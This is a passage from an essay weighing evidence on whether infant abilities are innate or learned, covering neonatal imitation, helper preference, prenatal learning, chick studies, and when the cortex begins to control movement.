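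In *Neonatal imitation in context* (2016), Nazim Keven and Kathleen Akins describe tongue protrusion as one of several repetitive mouth movements that begin in the womb and disappear before babies learn to eat solid food. They argue that these movements help the baby control its tongue and coordinate feeding, and so are unlikely to also serve as imitation. Davis and colleagues found that, of 21 published commentaries on the article, ten doubted newborn imitation, six defended it and five took no side.

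An early review by Moshe Anisfeld, summarised in *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, suggested that tongue protrusion was a special case. Researchers had found a significant effect in 12 of 23 tests of tongue protrusion, but in only 3 of 16 tests of mouth opening and 13 of 37 tests of other gestures. A general ability to imitate should not favour one gesture so strongly, but a habit of sticking out the tongue at interesting things would favour tongue protrusion.

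### The 2016 test and the reply

In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) compared each gesture with many others. They recruited 106 babies and tested them at about one, three, six and nine weeks of age. At each visit the babies saw or heard eleven things for a minute each: four facial gestures, two hand gestures, three sounds, a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening. The researchers counted how often each baby made the nine human gestures. After they excluded babies who slept or cried during a session, 64 remained for the analysis across all ages.

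If babies imitate tongue protrusion, they should stick out their tongues more often when they see that gesture than when they see any of the other ten displays. They did so more often than in response to the spoon, the box, the hand gestures and the sounds. But they stuck out their tongues about as often when an adult opened her mouth, smiled or looked sad. The results for smiling didn't fit imitation either, because babies smiled more often at an adult saying "mmm" than at one who was smiling.

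Oostenbroek and colleagues also reproduced the older positive findings by leaving out most of their controls. Babies seemed to imitate tongue protrusion at one week and at nine weeks when the researchers compared it only with mouth opening, a common design in earlier studies. There was no sign of imitation at any age when they used the happy face as the comparison instead.

Testing nine gestures at four ages gave 36 sets of data. In 14 of these, babies made the matching gesture significantly more often than they did in response to at least one control display, but they never made it significantly more often than in response to every control. If babies had responded identically to all the displays, chance would have produced at most about eight sets with a significant difference. Babies therefore respond differently to different displays, but not in the pattern that imitation would produce.

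In *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, Meltzoff, Murray and eleven other researchers who study newborn imitation argued that flaws in the 2016 study's design had made a positive result less likely. They also reanalysed its data and reported that the babies had imitated tongue protrusion after all.

The two sides can reach opposite conclusions from the same data partly because they apply different standards. Babies stuck out their tongues more for the matching gesture than for seven of the ten controls, so an analysis that pools the controls will tend to favour imitation. Oostenbroek and colleagues required more tongue protrusion for the matching gesture than for every control. Their comparison is more relevant because only the other moving faces are similar enough to separate copying from general interest. However, a difference can exist without being statistically significant,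 so the study does not rule out a small amount of imitation on top of a general response. The general-interest account is also incomplete. Oostenbroek and colleagues point out that if any active face makes babies stick out their tongues, it is unclear why an adult making sounds did not.

Another possible objection to the study by Oostenbroek and colleagues is that its demonstrations were too short. Each gesture was shown for 30 seconds in total. In Anisfeld's review, all 11 tests that found no matching tongue protrusion had demonstrated the gesture for less than 40 seconds, and every test that demonstrated it for more than 60 seconds found matching. But a longer demonstration also gives a baby more time to become interested, so this pattern could appear whether babies are imitating or sticking out their tongues from interest.

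### The meta-analysis

Davis and colleagues then combined 336 results from 26 papers on babies up to six weeks old. On average, babies made the matching gesture 0.68 standard deviations more often than in the control conditions, which psychologists would usually consider a medium to large effect.

They distrusted this average for two reasons. The least precise studies tended to report the largest effects, and no equally imprecise studies reported null or negative results to balance them, as one would expect if small studies that found nothing went unpublished. The size of the effect also depended on which group did the research. Six of the sixteen groups consistently found imitation, and the others did not.

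Defenders of newborn imitation proposed many explanations for failed replications, such as the baby's posture or how long the adult performed the gesture. Davis and colleagues tested 13 of these, and none explained the differences between studies. Some of the advice on how to run the test was also contradictory. Meltzoff and Moore recommended that babies not see the experimenter's face before the test, whereas Vincini, Jhang and colleagues (2017), in *Neonatal Imitation*, recommended a period of familiarisation first.

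Davis and colleagues leave open whether some laboratories use an effective method that nobody has described properly, or whether imitation does not exist and flexible analysis produced the positive results. The first possibility is hard to exclude because more than half of the studies did not report whether babies had already seen the experimenter's face. Davis and the six colleagues who wrote the meta-analysis had all worked on the 2016 study, so neither side of this dispute is independent.

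Positive results have continued to appear. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, analysed video of 42 babies up to three days old frame by frame and reported that they copied tongue protrusion, a head tilt and finger gestures. The babies also reportedly gradually suppressed similar movements that did not match. A general response to interesting sights would not obviously explain this suppression. Nagy also co-wrote the reply to Oostenbroek and colleagues, so a replication by a sceptical group would be especially informative.

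There is much stronger evidence that newborns stick out their tongues at some moving faces than that they copy what those faces do. Newborn imitation is too uncertain to support a theory of what is innate until researchers who disagree about it agree on a study design in advance and run the study together.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) tested babies of six and ten months with a short puppet show. A Climber tried and failed to get up a hill. A Helper puppet pushed it up, and a Hinderer puppet pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, nearly all the babies reached for the Helper. Many people took this as a sign that humans begin to judge others' behaviour in the first year of life.

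Critics soon suggested a simpler explanation. The Climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies might like whichever puppet they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the two explanations and concluded that the babies' preference depended on whether the Climber looked towards its goal. This answers the objection but does not show that other laboratories can find the same preference.

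Several attempts to replicate these findings have failed. In another of Hamlin and Wynn's experiments, a puppet tried to open a box, and 75% of nine-month-olds then chose the puppet that had helped it. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate this result, with a different team of experimenters each time, and failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, but used animated videos and somewhat older babies. Of the 32 babies, 16 reached for the Helper.

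The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested the hill scenario on hundreds of babies in dozens of laboratories, and only about half chose the Helper. A sample this large would very probably have revealed a preference as strong as the one in the 2007 study, so the effect in that scenario is either much weaker than it first seemed or absent at this age.

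Infants may still prefer helpers in other scenarios. Woo and colleagues tested 11-month-olds over Zoom with a scenario in which a puppet loses its ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. The babies looked longer at the helper than at the hinderer. When a puppet broke its usual pattern once in five actions, the evidence that babies preferred the kinder one was mixed at best, so the ability is limited even if the initial finding holds up.

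Woo and colleagues also say that meta-analyses support a preference for helpful characters even when they include failed replications. However, one of the two they cite dates from 2018, so it cannot include the 2020 replication. Looking and reaching are different measures, and a baby might watch a character longer without liking it more.

Even a robust preference at 11 months would not show whether the preference was innate or learned. Woo and colleagues suggest that evolution might have prepared infants to judge others before they have had much chance to learn socially. But an 11-month-old has spent most of a year with people who respond to crying, hand over toys and take things away, and could have learned that people who help are worth watching.

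### How much a baby could already have learned

Even a baby who is awake for only 8 hours a day gathers experience quickly. By three months it would have been awake for about 2.6 million seconds, compared with Byrnes's estimate of 4 million. The youngest babies in the study by Oostenbroek and colleagues, who averaged about 11 days old, would already have been awake for more than 300,000 seconds.

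The number of seconds a baby has been awake indicates how much opportunity it has had to learn, but whether it learned a particular ability depends more on whether its experience included anything relevant. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, cite evidence that by three months, babies' own experience of acting changes what they predict about other people's actions. So a baby who has held a few objects may understand reaching differently from one who has been awake just as long but has not held any.

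Babies may also learn for some time before their behaviour shows it. Cusack and colleagues propose that human babies begin with a period similar to the pretraining of a large AI model, in which they learn to represent the world but do not yet act on what they have learned. In their response, Zettersten and colleagues reject such a separate stage because they think babies pursue goals and learn from their own actions from the beginning. But if Cusack and colleagues are even partly right, an ability that appears suddenly at six months may have taken months to learn. Sudden appearance is therefore poor evidence that an ability was built in and simply matured.

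### Learning before birth

Testing a baby on its first day does not rule out earlier learning, because hearing begins well before birth. In *Of Human Bonding*, DeCasper and Fifer (1980) gave babies less than three days old a dummy connected to a tape player. Half of the babies heard their mother's voice if they paused for longer than usual between bursts of sucking, and another woman's voice if they paused for less time. The rule was reversed for the other half. The babies tended to adjust their pauses to hear their mother's voice.

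No gene could specify what a particular mother sounds like, so the babies must have learned it. However, they had already spent some time with their mothers after birth, so this experiment alone could not show when they had learned it.

In *Prenatal Maternal Speech Influences Newborns' Perception of Speech Sounds*, DeCasper and Spence (1986) tested for learning before birth by controlling what the babies heard. They asked pregnant women to read a particular children's story aloud repeatedly during the last weeks of pregnancy. After birth, the babies could choose between recordings by changing how they sucked, and they chose that story more often than an unfamiliar one. They did so even when a different woman was reading, so they had learned something about the story itself, most likely its rhythm and melody. Babies whose mothers had not read the story showed no such preference.

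The method is useful in other studies too. The experimenters chose the story arbitrarily, so neither evolution nor ordinary family life could explain why the babies preferred it. A preference for human speech over other sounds is much harder to interpret, because every hearing baby has been exposed to speech in the womb.

Zettersten and colleagues refer to evidence that fetuses also learn how their own movements relate to the sensations that follow. If so, a newborn that brings its hand accurately to its mouth may have practised for weeks before birth. Vision is a better place to look for unlearned abilities, because there is little to see in the womb.

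### Do retinal waves count as experience?

Before an animal can see, bursts of activity called *retinal waves* spread across its retina without any light. They reach the brain through the same nerves that later carry images. Byrnes suggests they may be "fake sensory data" for the cortex.

Retinal waves need not be random. Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal Waves Prime Visual Motion Detection by Simulating Future Optic Flow*, found a period in young mice when the waves mostly move as an image would if the mouse were walking forwards. When the researchers disrupted this pattern, cells that respond to particular directions of movement developed differently in the superior colliculus, which Byrnes places in the Steering Subsystem. Spontaneous activity can thus help to wire a region that does not learn from scratch, so finding that waves shape a region does not show whether that region learns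 from scratch.

Whether waves count as training data depends on which distinction is being drawn. Under the definitions used here, a region has learned if a learning rule changes its connections in response to waves and the region becomes useful as a result. But it has learned from a signal that evolution supplied, not from the outside world, so a nativist could fairly call the outcome innate, as with the song of Byrnes's imaginary bird.

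The distinction matters to an engineer because the useful information would then be in the wave generator, and a copy of the cortex's learning rules would not include it. It is unclear how much would be missing. Waves are repetitive and probably contain very little information compared with months of looking at real scenes. They may only speed up early development, although a small amount of well-chosen training at the start could also help later learning succeed.

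A visual system could plausibly learn from waves that neighbouring points tend to be active together, or that edges move in consistent directions. It is much harder to see how a baby could learn from them that objects are solid or that helpers are good. In *Learning Innate Face Preferences*, however, Bednar and Miikkulainen (2003) trained a simulated visual system on internally generated patterns of three blobs, and it came to prefer faces. This shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that human fetuses generate such patterns.

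### Chicks that have never seen anything

Researchers can keep chicks in darkness until an experiment begins, which they cannot do with human babies. A chick can walk and approach things soon after hatching. If its egg develops and hatches in darkness, the first display in the experiment is the first thing it sees, so any preference it shows immediately cannot come from earlier visual experience.

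Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, gave chicks a choice between films of moving dots. In some films, a few dots marked the joints of a walking animal, which is enough for people to recognise an animal at once. In others, the dots moved in different ways. The chicks tended to approach the walking animal, but they did not prefer a hen to a cat. They seem to hatch with a preference for the way animals with backbones move, rather than an image of their mother.

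Rosa-Salva, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Faces Are Special for Newly Hatched Chicks*, found that chicks that had never seen a face preferred a simple face-like pattern to the same features in a different arrangement. They also tested whether a preference for patterns with more features in the upper half could explain the result, and it did not.

These preferences probably help chicks to *imprint*, which means learning in early life which individual to follow. A rough preference leads the chick towards a living animal, usually its mother, and the chick then learns what she looks like. Imprinting is fast, so a chick may start learning during the test itself. Its first approach is therefore better evidence of an unlearned preference than its behaviour several minutes later. Keeping chicks in darkness prevents them from learning by sight, but the retina is still spontaneously active,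 so they could still learn from these internally generated signals.

The chick results show that a vertebrate can evolve a preference for faces or animal movement that does not depend on visual experience, but they do not show that humans did. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years, and the bird forebrain has no six-layered cortex. A chick must follow its mother within days to survive, whereas a human baby is carried for months and gains less from recognising a walking animal at birth. Human newborns also tend to follow face-like patterns with their eyes, but most have seen real faces before they are tested.

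### What the two checks can settle

A claimed ability can fail the first check even when the behaviour is real. If babies do not imitate, they still stick out their tongues, and that movement may be hardwired. A null result is also evidence only against effects large enough for the study to detect. The ManyBabies result is strong evidence against the large preference reported in 2007, but it could not rule out a weak preference, shown by only a few more babies than expected by chance.

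The second check can show that babies learned something if their response depends on an arbitrary experience, as it did with the story. Showing that they did not learn it is much harder, because researchers must know that the relevant experience never occurred. They can arrange this for a chick but almost never for a child. For most human abilities that appear after the first few days, the check can show at most that babies had the opportunity to learn. This does not prove that they learned the ability, just as early appearance does not prove that an ability is innate.

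An ability that passes both checks is a good candidate for innate behaviour, but it is not by itself evidence against a cortex that learns from scratch. Byrnes expects newborns to have many such abilities and attributes them to the brainstem and hypothalamus. For example, a visually inexperienced chick would approach a face whether its preference came from a hardwired midbrain detector or from innate knowledge in the forebrain.

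## Finding out which part of the brain produces an infant's behaviour

If a newborn shows an ability it did not learn, Byrnes's third check is to find which part of the brain produces it. A circuit in the brainstem or hypothalamus would fit his hypothesis, but one in the cortex would count against it. Watching the baby rarely reveals which part is responsible, because a turn of the head looks the same whichever part started it. Researchers therefore study which parts of a young brain can control movement and record which parts are active while the baby looks or listens.

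### The argument from movement

Psychologists infer what babies know from movements such as looking, sucking and reaching. In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (2023), Blumberg and Adolph point out that treating these movements as evidence of knowledge stored in the cortex assumes that the cortex can influence the muscles. They argue that it cannot do so at birth, and estimate that in humans it begins to at about three to six months.

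If they are right, there are two ways to interpret a clever behaviour in a newborn. Some part of the brain below the cortex may produce it, in which case the baby's ability and the adult's depend on different circuits. Alternatively, the behaviour may not show that the baby has the ability. Neither interpretation supports the view, common among defenders of core knowledge, that the same systems of knowledge persist from birth to adulthood.

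Newborn behaviour could come almost entirely from below the cortex even if Byrnes is wrong that the cortex learns from scratch. Suppose the newborn cortex contained an innate concept of number but could not move the eyes or the head. No looking-time experiment on newborns would reveal that concept. Showing that the cortex does not control newborn behaviour would therefore not show that it lacks innate concepts.

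### When the cortex begins to control movement

In adult mammals, neurons in the primary motor cortex fire just before a movement, and a weak electric current applied there makes part of the body move. Researchers can look for when the cortex begins to control movement by stimulating many points in the motor cortex of anaesthetised animals of different ages and noting which points produce a movement.

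In 25-day-old rats, stimulating the motor cortex with an electric current produces only the simplest forelimb movements, such as extending the wrist. By 30 days it also produces grasping, and the movements become more complex until about day 60, when the rat is an adult. The motor cortex is already active in 20-day-old rats, but its neurons fire after the limb has moved, so they are probably responding to the movement and not causing it. Fibres from the motor cortex connect to the spinal cord within days of birth, at least three weeks before the cortex can use them to move a limb.

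Cats are a better comparison for humans because they are nearly as mature at birth as human babies. Blumberg and Adolph report that stimulating a kitten's motor cortex before day 60 produced movement at only 5% of the sites tested. The proportion reached the adult level of about 67% between days 81 and 90. Kittens walk and pounce long before that, so other circuits must control those movements.

Nobody can do this experiment on human babies. The two psychologists estimated the human age from a comparison of 271 developmental events, such as eye opening and the first steps, in 18 species of mammal. The events occur in much the same order in each species, but take days in rats, weeks in cats and months in humans. *Infant action and cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023), a later reply to critics, added data from macaques and raised the estimate for the human motor cortex to at least six months.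 Lining humans up exactly with the other three species would have given about 14 months, by which age many children can walk. The comparison is therefore better evidence that cortical control starts late than that it starts in any particular month.

In human adults, a stroke in the motor cortex often causes immediate paralysis. A similar stroke around the time of birth causes no detectable motor disability at first, and disability typically appears only after at least six months. The simplest explanation is that the damaged tissue was not yet controlling movement. Aslin, Fox and colleagues warn in *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition* that such cases are harder to interpret because a young brain can reorganise after an injury. However, to explain this pattern, reorganisation would have to compensate for the damage almost at once and then fail months later.

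A magnetic pulse applied through the skull can activate a newborn's motor cortex. Blumberg and Adolph wrote in their original article that such pulses elicit movements in newborns, but in their reply they wrote that the pulses cause electrical activity in the arm muscles without producing movement. Even the second description implies a working connection from cortex to muscle at birth. Blumberg and Adolph answer that such a connection need not contribute to the baby's behaviour.

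The animal experiments have a related limitation. A current too weak to start a movement might still alter one that the brainstem had already started, but experiments on anaesthetised animals would miss this effect because the animals are not already moving. These experiments are good evidence that the cortex is not the main controller of a newborn's limbs, but weaker evidence that it has no influence on them.

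### The eyes are a special case

Most of this evidence is about limb movements, but most experiments on infant cognition measure looking. In adults, an area called the frontal eye field helps direct the eyes by sending signals to the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that also detects threats in mice.

The evidence that this system is immature in babies is indirect. Blumberg and Adolph point out that connections from the primary visual cortex to neighbouring visual areas do not seem to develop until after four months of age. Researchers cannot detect the long tracts between the parietal and frontal areas until three months or later. An electrical signal that precedes planned eye movements in adults is absent in six-month-olds and still weaker in one-year-olds than in adults.

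Aslin and colleagues object that none of this directly shows that a baby's cortex is disconnected from the circuits that move its eyes. In adults, the primary visual cortex sends signals directly to the superior colliculus, so immature connections between areas of the cortex would not necessarily cut the eyes off from the cortex. In their reply, Blumberg and Adolph acknowledge that they found no study in any species that stimulated the cortex to test when it gains control of the eyes. Their argument is therefore weakest for eye movements, the measure that infant researchers use most.

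### What the brain can do without a cortex

The brainstem can control complex movements very early in life. In one-week-old rats, neurons in the red nucleus, a part of the midbrain, fire before the forelimb moves, and stimulating these neurons moves the limb. In two-day-old kittens, stimulating the superior colliculus moves the eyes, limbs, neck, whiskers and ears. In adult monkeys, stimulating the superior colliculus can also produce reaching.

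The brainstem may also make distinctions that psychologists once attributed to the cortex. In the 1980s, researchers showed newborns bars tilted at 45 degrees until they lost interest. The newborns looked longer again when the bars tilted the other way. The researchers took this as evidence that the cortex was involved, because they believed only the visual cortex had neurons sensitive to the angle of a line. Blumberg and Adolph note that such neurons have since been found in the superior colliculus and even in the retina. Electrical recordings suggest that the human visual cortex becomes sensitive to orientation only at about six weeks. Concluding that only the cortex could produce a behaviour is therefore only as reliable as current knowledge of what the rest of the brain can do.

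Animals that have lost their cortex provide a more direct test. Byrnes cites a 1982 study by Carter, Witt, Kolb and Whishaw in which infant rats without a cortex appeared to suckle normally and grew into healthy adults. A newborn Virginia opossum, after 11 to 13 days in the womb, climbs into its mother's pouch and attaches itself to one of her 13 teats. It is less obvious that a brainstem could guide this behaviour. Byrnes suggests that a newborn could find a teat by moving towards a stronger smell and turning at random when something blocks its way. Simple rules like these might be enough to produce the behaviour, but his suggestion is not evidence that opossums use them.

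Children with hydranencephaly are born with almost no cortex, and fluid fills most of the space the cerebral hemispheres normally occupy. Newborns with this condition may suck, cry and move much as other babies do, so doctors sometimes miss it at first. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children, aged 5 to 17, born with little or no cortex. The children could tell familiar people from strangers, had musical preferences and learned simple associations.

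These cases show that the rest of the brain can produce a surprising range of behaviour, but it may not produce the same behaviour in an ordinary baby, because a brain that develops without a cortex may organise itself differently. Some of the children may also have had small areas of working cortex. The striatum and cerebellum, which Byrnes thinks learn from scratch, may remain too, so the behaviour may not come from the Steering Subsystem alone.

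### Why newborns look at faces

Newborn face preference is the best-studied behaviour that researchers attribute to the brainstem. In 1975 Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu tested 40 babies about nine minutes after birth. They held a head-shaped paddle above each baby, moved it slowly to one side, and measured how far the baby's eyes and head turned to follow it. The babies followed a paddle with a face drawn on it further than a blank paddle or either of two paddles with scrambled facial features.

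Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1991 with babies in their first hour of life and again found a preference for the face. They also tested older babies and found that the tendency to follow faces further than other patterns declined in the second month. This decline is odd, because the babies were seeing faces every day and that experience should have strengthened the ability.

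Morton and Johnson (1991) explained it by proposing two processes. Conspec is an innate mechanism below the cortex that turns a newborn towards anything with the rough layout of a face. Conlern is a system in the cortex that learns about faces from what the baby looks at. Conspec ensures that Conlern gets plenty of faces to learn from, and the decline in the second month occurs as the developing cortex begins to suppress Conspec. This closely resembles Byrnes's division, in which Conspec would belong to the Steering Subsystem and Conlern to the Learning Subsystem.

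The details of newborns' preference for faces fit a crude detector. *Face processing in animal models* describes newborns preferring three black squares in an upside-down triangle, roughly where two eyes and a mouth would be. The preference also depends on contrast, which would help a baby with blurred vision find the dark areas around the eyes. A later version of the theory gives eye contact a larger role, according to the review *Face Processing in Early Development*.

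Several findings point to the superior colliculus. In 1998 Francesca Simion and colleagues covered one of each newborn's eyes and found a preference for face-like patterns only on the outer side of the open eye's field of view. Researchers think this side has a stronger connection to the superior colliculus. If they are right, the result suggests that the colliculus is involved. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can still process faces to some extent. *Fast Detector/First Responder*, a review of the route from the superior colliculus to the pulvinar (part of the thalamus), concludes that structures below the cortex very likely control visually guided behaviour in newborns. This conclusion depends partly on the immaturity of the cortex, so it is not fully independent of the argument from movement.

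Not everyone accepts that newborns have a face detector. Newborns also prefer non-face patterns with more elements in the upper half, so a general bias towards top-heavy patterns could explain why they look at faces. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, a review, describes this top-heavy preference disappearing by three months, when babies prefer only faces. Chicks prefer faces even when a top-heavy bias cannot explain the result, but humans may be different. A top-heavy bias present at birth would also be innate behaviour, so which account is right matters little for the question of what newborn behaviour reveals.

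A more serious complication comes from *Modeling the Minimal Newborn's Intersubjective Mind*, in which Pitti, Kuniyoshi and colleagues (2013) simulated the superior colliculus of a fetus. They propose that it aligns its map of touch on the face with its map of vision, and that this alignment supports the preference for faces at birth. The preference would then come from the brainstem but depend partly on what the fetus had felt in the womb. The model shows only that this could happen, but that possibility means that tracing a behaviour to the brainstem does not by itself prove that experience played no part.

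The early mechanism may persist after the decline in the second month. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* raises the possibility that it still helps adults to detect faces quickly, while newer biases from the cortex compete with it. If so, a two-month-old's behaviour could reflect both systems at once, and the decline alone would not show whether the early mechanism had stopped working or was competing with a newer one.

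### Newborns also act on what they have learned

The argument from movement fits Byrnes's hypothesis imperfectly, because some newborn behaviour depends on learned content. As described earlier, newborns changed how they sucked in order to hear a story their mothers had read aloud during pregnancy. They also look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's, a preference they must have learned after birth.

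If the cortex cannot influence the mouth or the eyes at this age, some other part of the brain must use the learned information to guide the movement. The same problem arises for Blumberg and Adolph in an experiment where newborns of French mothers lay on a small skateboard and moved their limbs more when they heard French than when they heard English. They reply that the brainstem processes different speech sounds differently and might tell the languages apart. They also note that newborns of English-speaking mothers did not show the effect, so it may not be real. If it is real, the babies presumably learned in the womb which language was familiar.

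Byrnes could say that the striatum or the cerebellum stores what the baby has learned. He could also say that the cortex has more influence at birth than Blumberg and Adolph allow, but this would weaken the argument that newborn behaviour comes from below the cortex. Or he could say that the brainstem can learn more than his hypothesis suggests, which would weaken his division of the brain. Evidence from children born with almost no cortex gives some support to the idea that other regions can learn to recognise familiar people, but it does not show which regions do so in a healthy newborn.

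This difficulty means that researchers should not assume that everything a newborn does is unlearned just because its cortex is immature. The difficulty does not affect the claim that unlearned newborn behaviour comes mostly from the brainstem.

### Recording the brain instead of movement

Brain recordings can detect activity in the cortex whether or not it affects movement. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures electrical activity through the scalp. It shows precisely when the brain responds but only roughly where. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates neural activity much more precisely by measuring changes in blood oxygen, but the baby must stay awake and fairly still in a scanner.

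In 2019 Marco Buiatti and colleagues recorded EEG from babies one to four days old while simple patterns faded in and out. An upright face-like pattern produced a stronger response than the same pattern upside down. The estimated sources of this response included areas of the cortex that process faces in adults. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* interprets this as a sign that a slower route through the cortex operates alongside the fast route below it. Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues also used EEG to study responses to faces in newborns, who have had little time to learn (*Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, 2025).

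Studies of slightly older babies have given mixed results. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) showed 45 infants a rapid stream of pictures in which every fifth picture belonged to the same category. If an infant's brain responded differently to that category, it would produce a signal at one fifth of the picture rate. The 17 infants aged three to four months responded strongly to the pictures in general but showed no reliable signal for faces, while the 14 infants aged four to six months did. Reliable signals for limbs and corridors appeared at six to eight months.

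An earlier study, *Rapid categorization of natural face images in the infant right hemisphere*, also found a response to faces in 15 infants aged four to six months. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, used larger, brighter pictures with smoother backgrounds, because younger babies might have failed to pick out the faces in earlier studies. They conclude that the response emerges before four months. The lack of a response at three months can therefore be due to the pictures as well as the brain.

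An fMRI study, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), found evidence of categories at an even earlier age. The researchers scanned 130 awake babies at about two months and got usable data from 101. They showed the babies 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories such as cats, trees and shopping carts, and compared the patterns of activity that different pictures produced in the cortex.

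In the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns of activity than pictures from different categories. The patterns also separated animate from inanimate things. The match with a model based on this separation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures allow for differences in the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the objects in the pictures.

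However, a brain can group pictures of cats together without having a concept of a cat. The patterns could reflect shapes or textures that cats share, since the study controlled for only four simple properties. The study excluded faces because humans might have specialised mechanisms for them. It is therefore evidence about categories in general and does not directly contradict the absence of a face response at three to four months.

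The methods may also explain part of the difference. O'Doherty and colleagues showed each picture for three seconds, and Yan and colleagues for less than a quarter of a second. O'Doherty and colleagues also found that the cortex at the side of the head was much less mature than the ventral cortex, with similarities between infant and adult patterns at two months of 0.12 and 0.58 respectively. EEG electrodes over the side of the head might therefore miss categories that fMRI can detect deeper in the brain.

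### Activity is not the same as control

Aslin and colleagues argue that brain recordings and infant behaviour agree too often to be a coincidence. Newborns look longer at faces, and their EEG responses distinguish faces from other patterns. One-month-olds change how they suck when they hear a new speech sound, and fMRI detects responses to speech at two months. If the cortex's responses and the baby's behaviour both reflect the same distinctions, the cortex plausibly helps produce the behaviour.

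But behaviour and cortical activity could also match because the brain areas that produce them receive information from the same source. If the superior colliculus turned a baby towards a face and the cortex then received a clearer view of it, researchers would find both looking and cortical activity, even though the cortex had not caused the baby to look. Blumberg and Adolph use infant rats to show that such a match can be misleading. Recordings from single cells show that neurons in a young rat's motor cortex become active just after a movement. A slower method such as fMRI would not distinguish this from activity just before the movement, and researchers using it would probably have concluded that the motor cortex caused the movement.

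At two months, a baby's cortex evidently contains information that has no obvious effect on behaviour. O'Doherty and colleagues note that the cortex distinguishes animate from inanimate things at this age, but babies do not do so in looking experiments until about ten months. The looking experiments may be less sensitive than the brain measurements.

This distinction helps defend the claim that young babies' behaviour comes mostly from below the cortex, but not the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. If the cortex could recognise categories at birth without having learned them, Byrnes could not dismiss the finding just by pointing out that the baby did not act on it. He would have to show that the recognition was not useful, which would be difficult if other parts of the brain, such as the striatum, could learn from it straight away.

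### Could the cortex learn this in two months?

The babies in O'Doherty and colleagues' study were on average 2.4 months past their due dates. They had therefore been awake for roughly 2 million seconds, though their vision was still blurred.

O'Doherty and colleagues compared the babies' brain activity with that of an artificial neural network for recognising objects. The network matched the babies' activity better after training than with random starting weights. A version trained on pictures without labels also matched well, which matters because two-month-olds aren't taught the names of what they see. A general-purpose system can therefore learn similar patterns from images alone, but the babies may not have learned theirs, because evolution could have produced patterns that resemble the ones a network learns. The researchers leave the question open and suggest that innate responsiveness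 to categories might work together with rapid learning.

The study's sample could help show whether visual experience builds the categories. Of the 130 babies scanned, 29 had been born prematurely, and the researchers scheduled the scans by due date instead of date of birth. A premature baby would therefore have had more visual experience than a full-term baby at the same stage of maturation. If experience builds the categories, premature babies should have clearer ones. The two groups are not perfectly matched, however, because premature birth can affect health and these babies had spent time in intensive care. The researchers plan to compare the groups in future work.

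Two months of learning cannot explain a result in newborns, so the EEG result at one to four days challenges Byrnes more than the much larger fMRI study does. Even so, babies who were a few days old had already seen real faces. Signals from below the cortex could also have made the cortex respond more strongly to the upright pattern without the cortex itself telling the patterns apart. Raising monkeys without faces gives researchers far more control over early exposure to faces.

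### A sudden or a gradual change

Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, propose that the cortex influences behaviour from the start, weakly at first and then steadily more over the first year. They argue that this fits everything Blumberg and Adolph report. Aslin and colleagues similarly suggest that a system in the cortex gradually learns to adjust what the older system below it does, which would be easier if the two had worked together from the start.

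In their reply, Blumberg and Adolph say that stimulation produces no movement at one age and becomes increasingly effective after that, which suggests a real starting point. But a gradual increase from a very weak influence would be hard to tell from a late start, since any method will miss a weak enough influence. For limbs, Blumberg and Adolph's evidence is still better than that of their critics, who cite no experiment in which a newborn's cortex affects its limb movements. For eyes, neither side has the experiment it needs.

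Both accounts attribute most of a newborn's behaviour to structures below the cortex, so they lead to similar interpretations of it. They differ more at two or three months, when a modest influence from the cortex could be enough to make a baby look slightly longer at one display than another. Looking-time experiments often depend on such small differences.

Liu and colleagues also object to treating structures below the cortex as incapable of abstract thought. In adults, studies have linked the superior colliculus to sorting images into categories, and other areas below the cortex to number and to the control of attention. If Liu and colleagues are right, a newborn's response to number could come from the brainstem and still be related to what adults do. Byrnes's division could still hold, but the Steering Subsystem would contain more than reflexes and simple detectors. An engineer who copied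 only the learning algorithm would then leave out more than Byrnes's account suggests.

### The hypothalamus

Very little of this evidence is about the hypothalamus. The stimulation experiments concern the motor cortex and the midbrain, and the explanation for newborn face preference concerns the superior colliculus and its connections. Blumberg and Adolph attribute newborn movement to the brainstem. Rats and children without a cortex usually still have a hypothalamus, but they also have a brainstem, so their behaviour cannot show what the hypothalamus contributes.

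A few older findings separate the brainstem's role from the forebrain's. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner studied newborns with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain is missing. They reacted to sweet, sour and bitter tastes with much the same facial expressions as other newborns, which suggests that the brainstem can produce these expressions with little help from the forebrain. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren reported on adult rats whose brainstems they had disconnected from the forebrain, including the hypothalamus. The rats swallowed sweet liquids placed in their mouths and rejected bitter ones, but they did not look for food.

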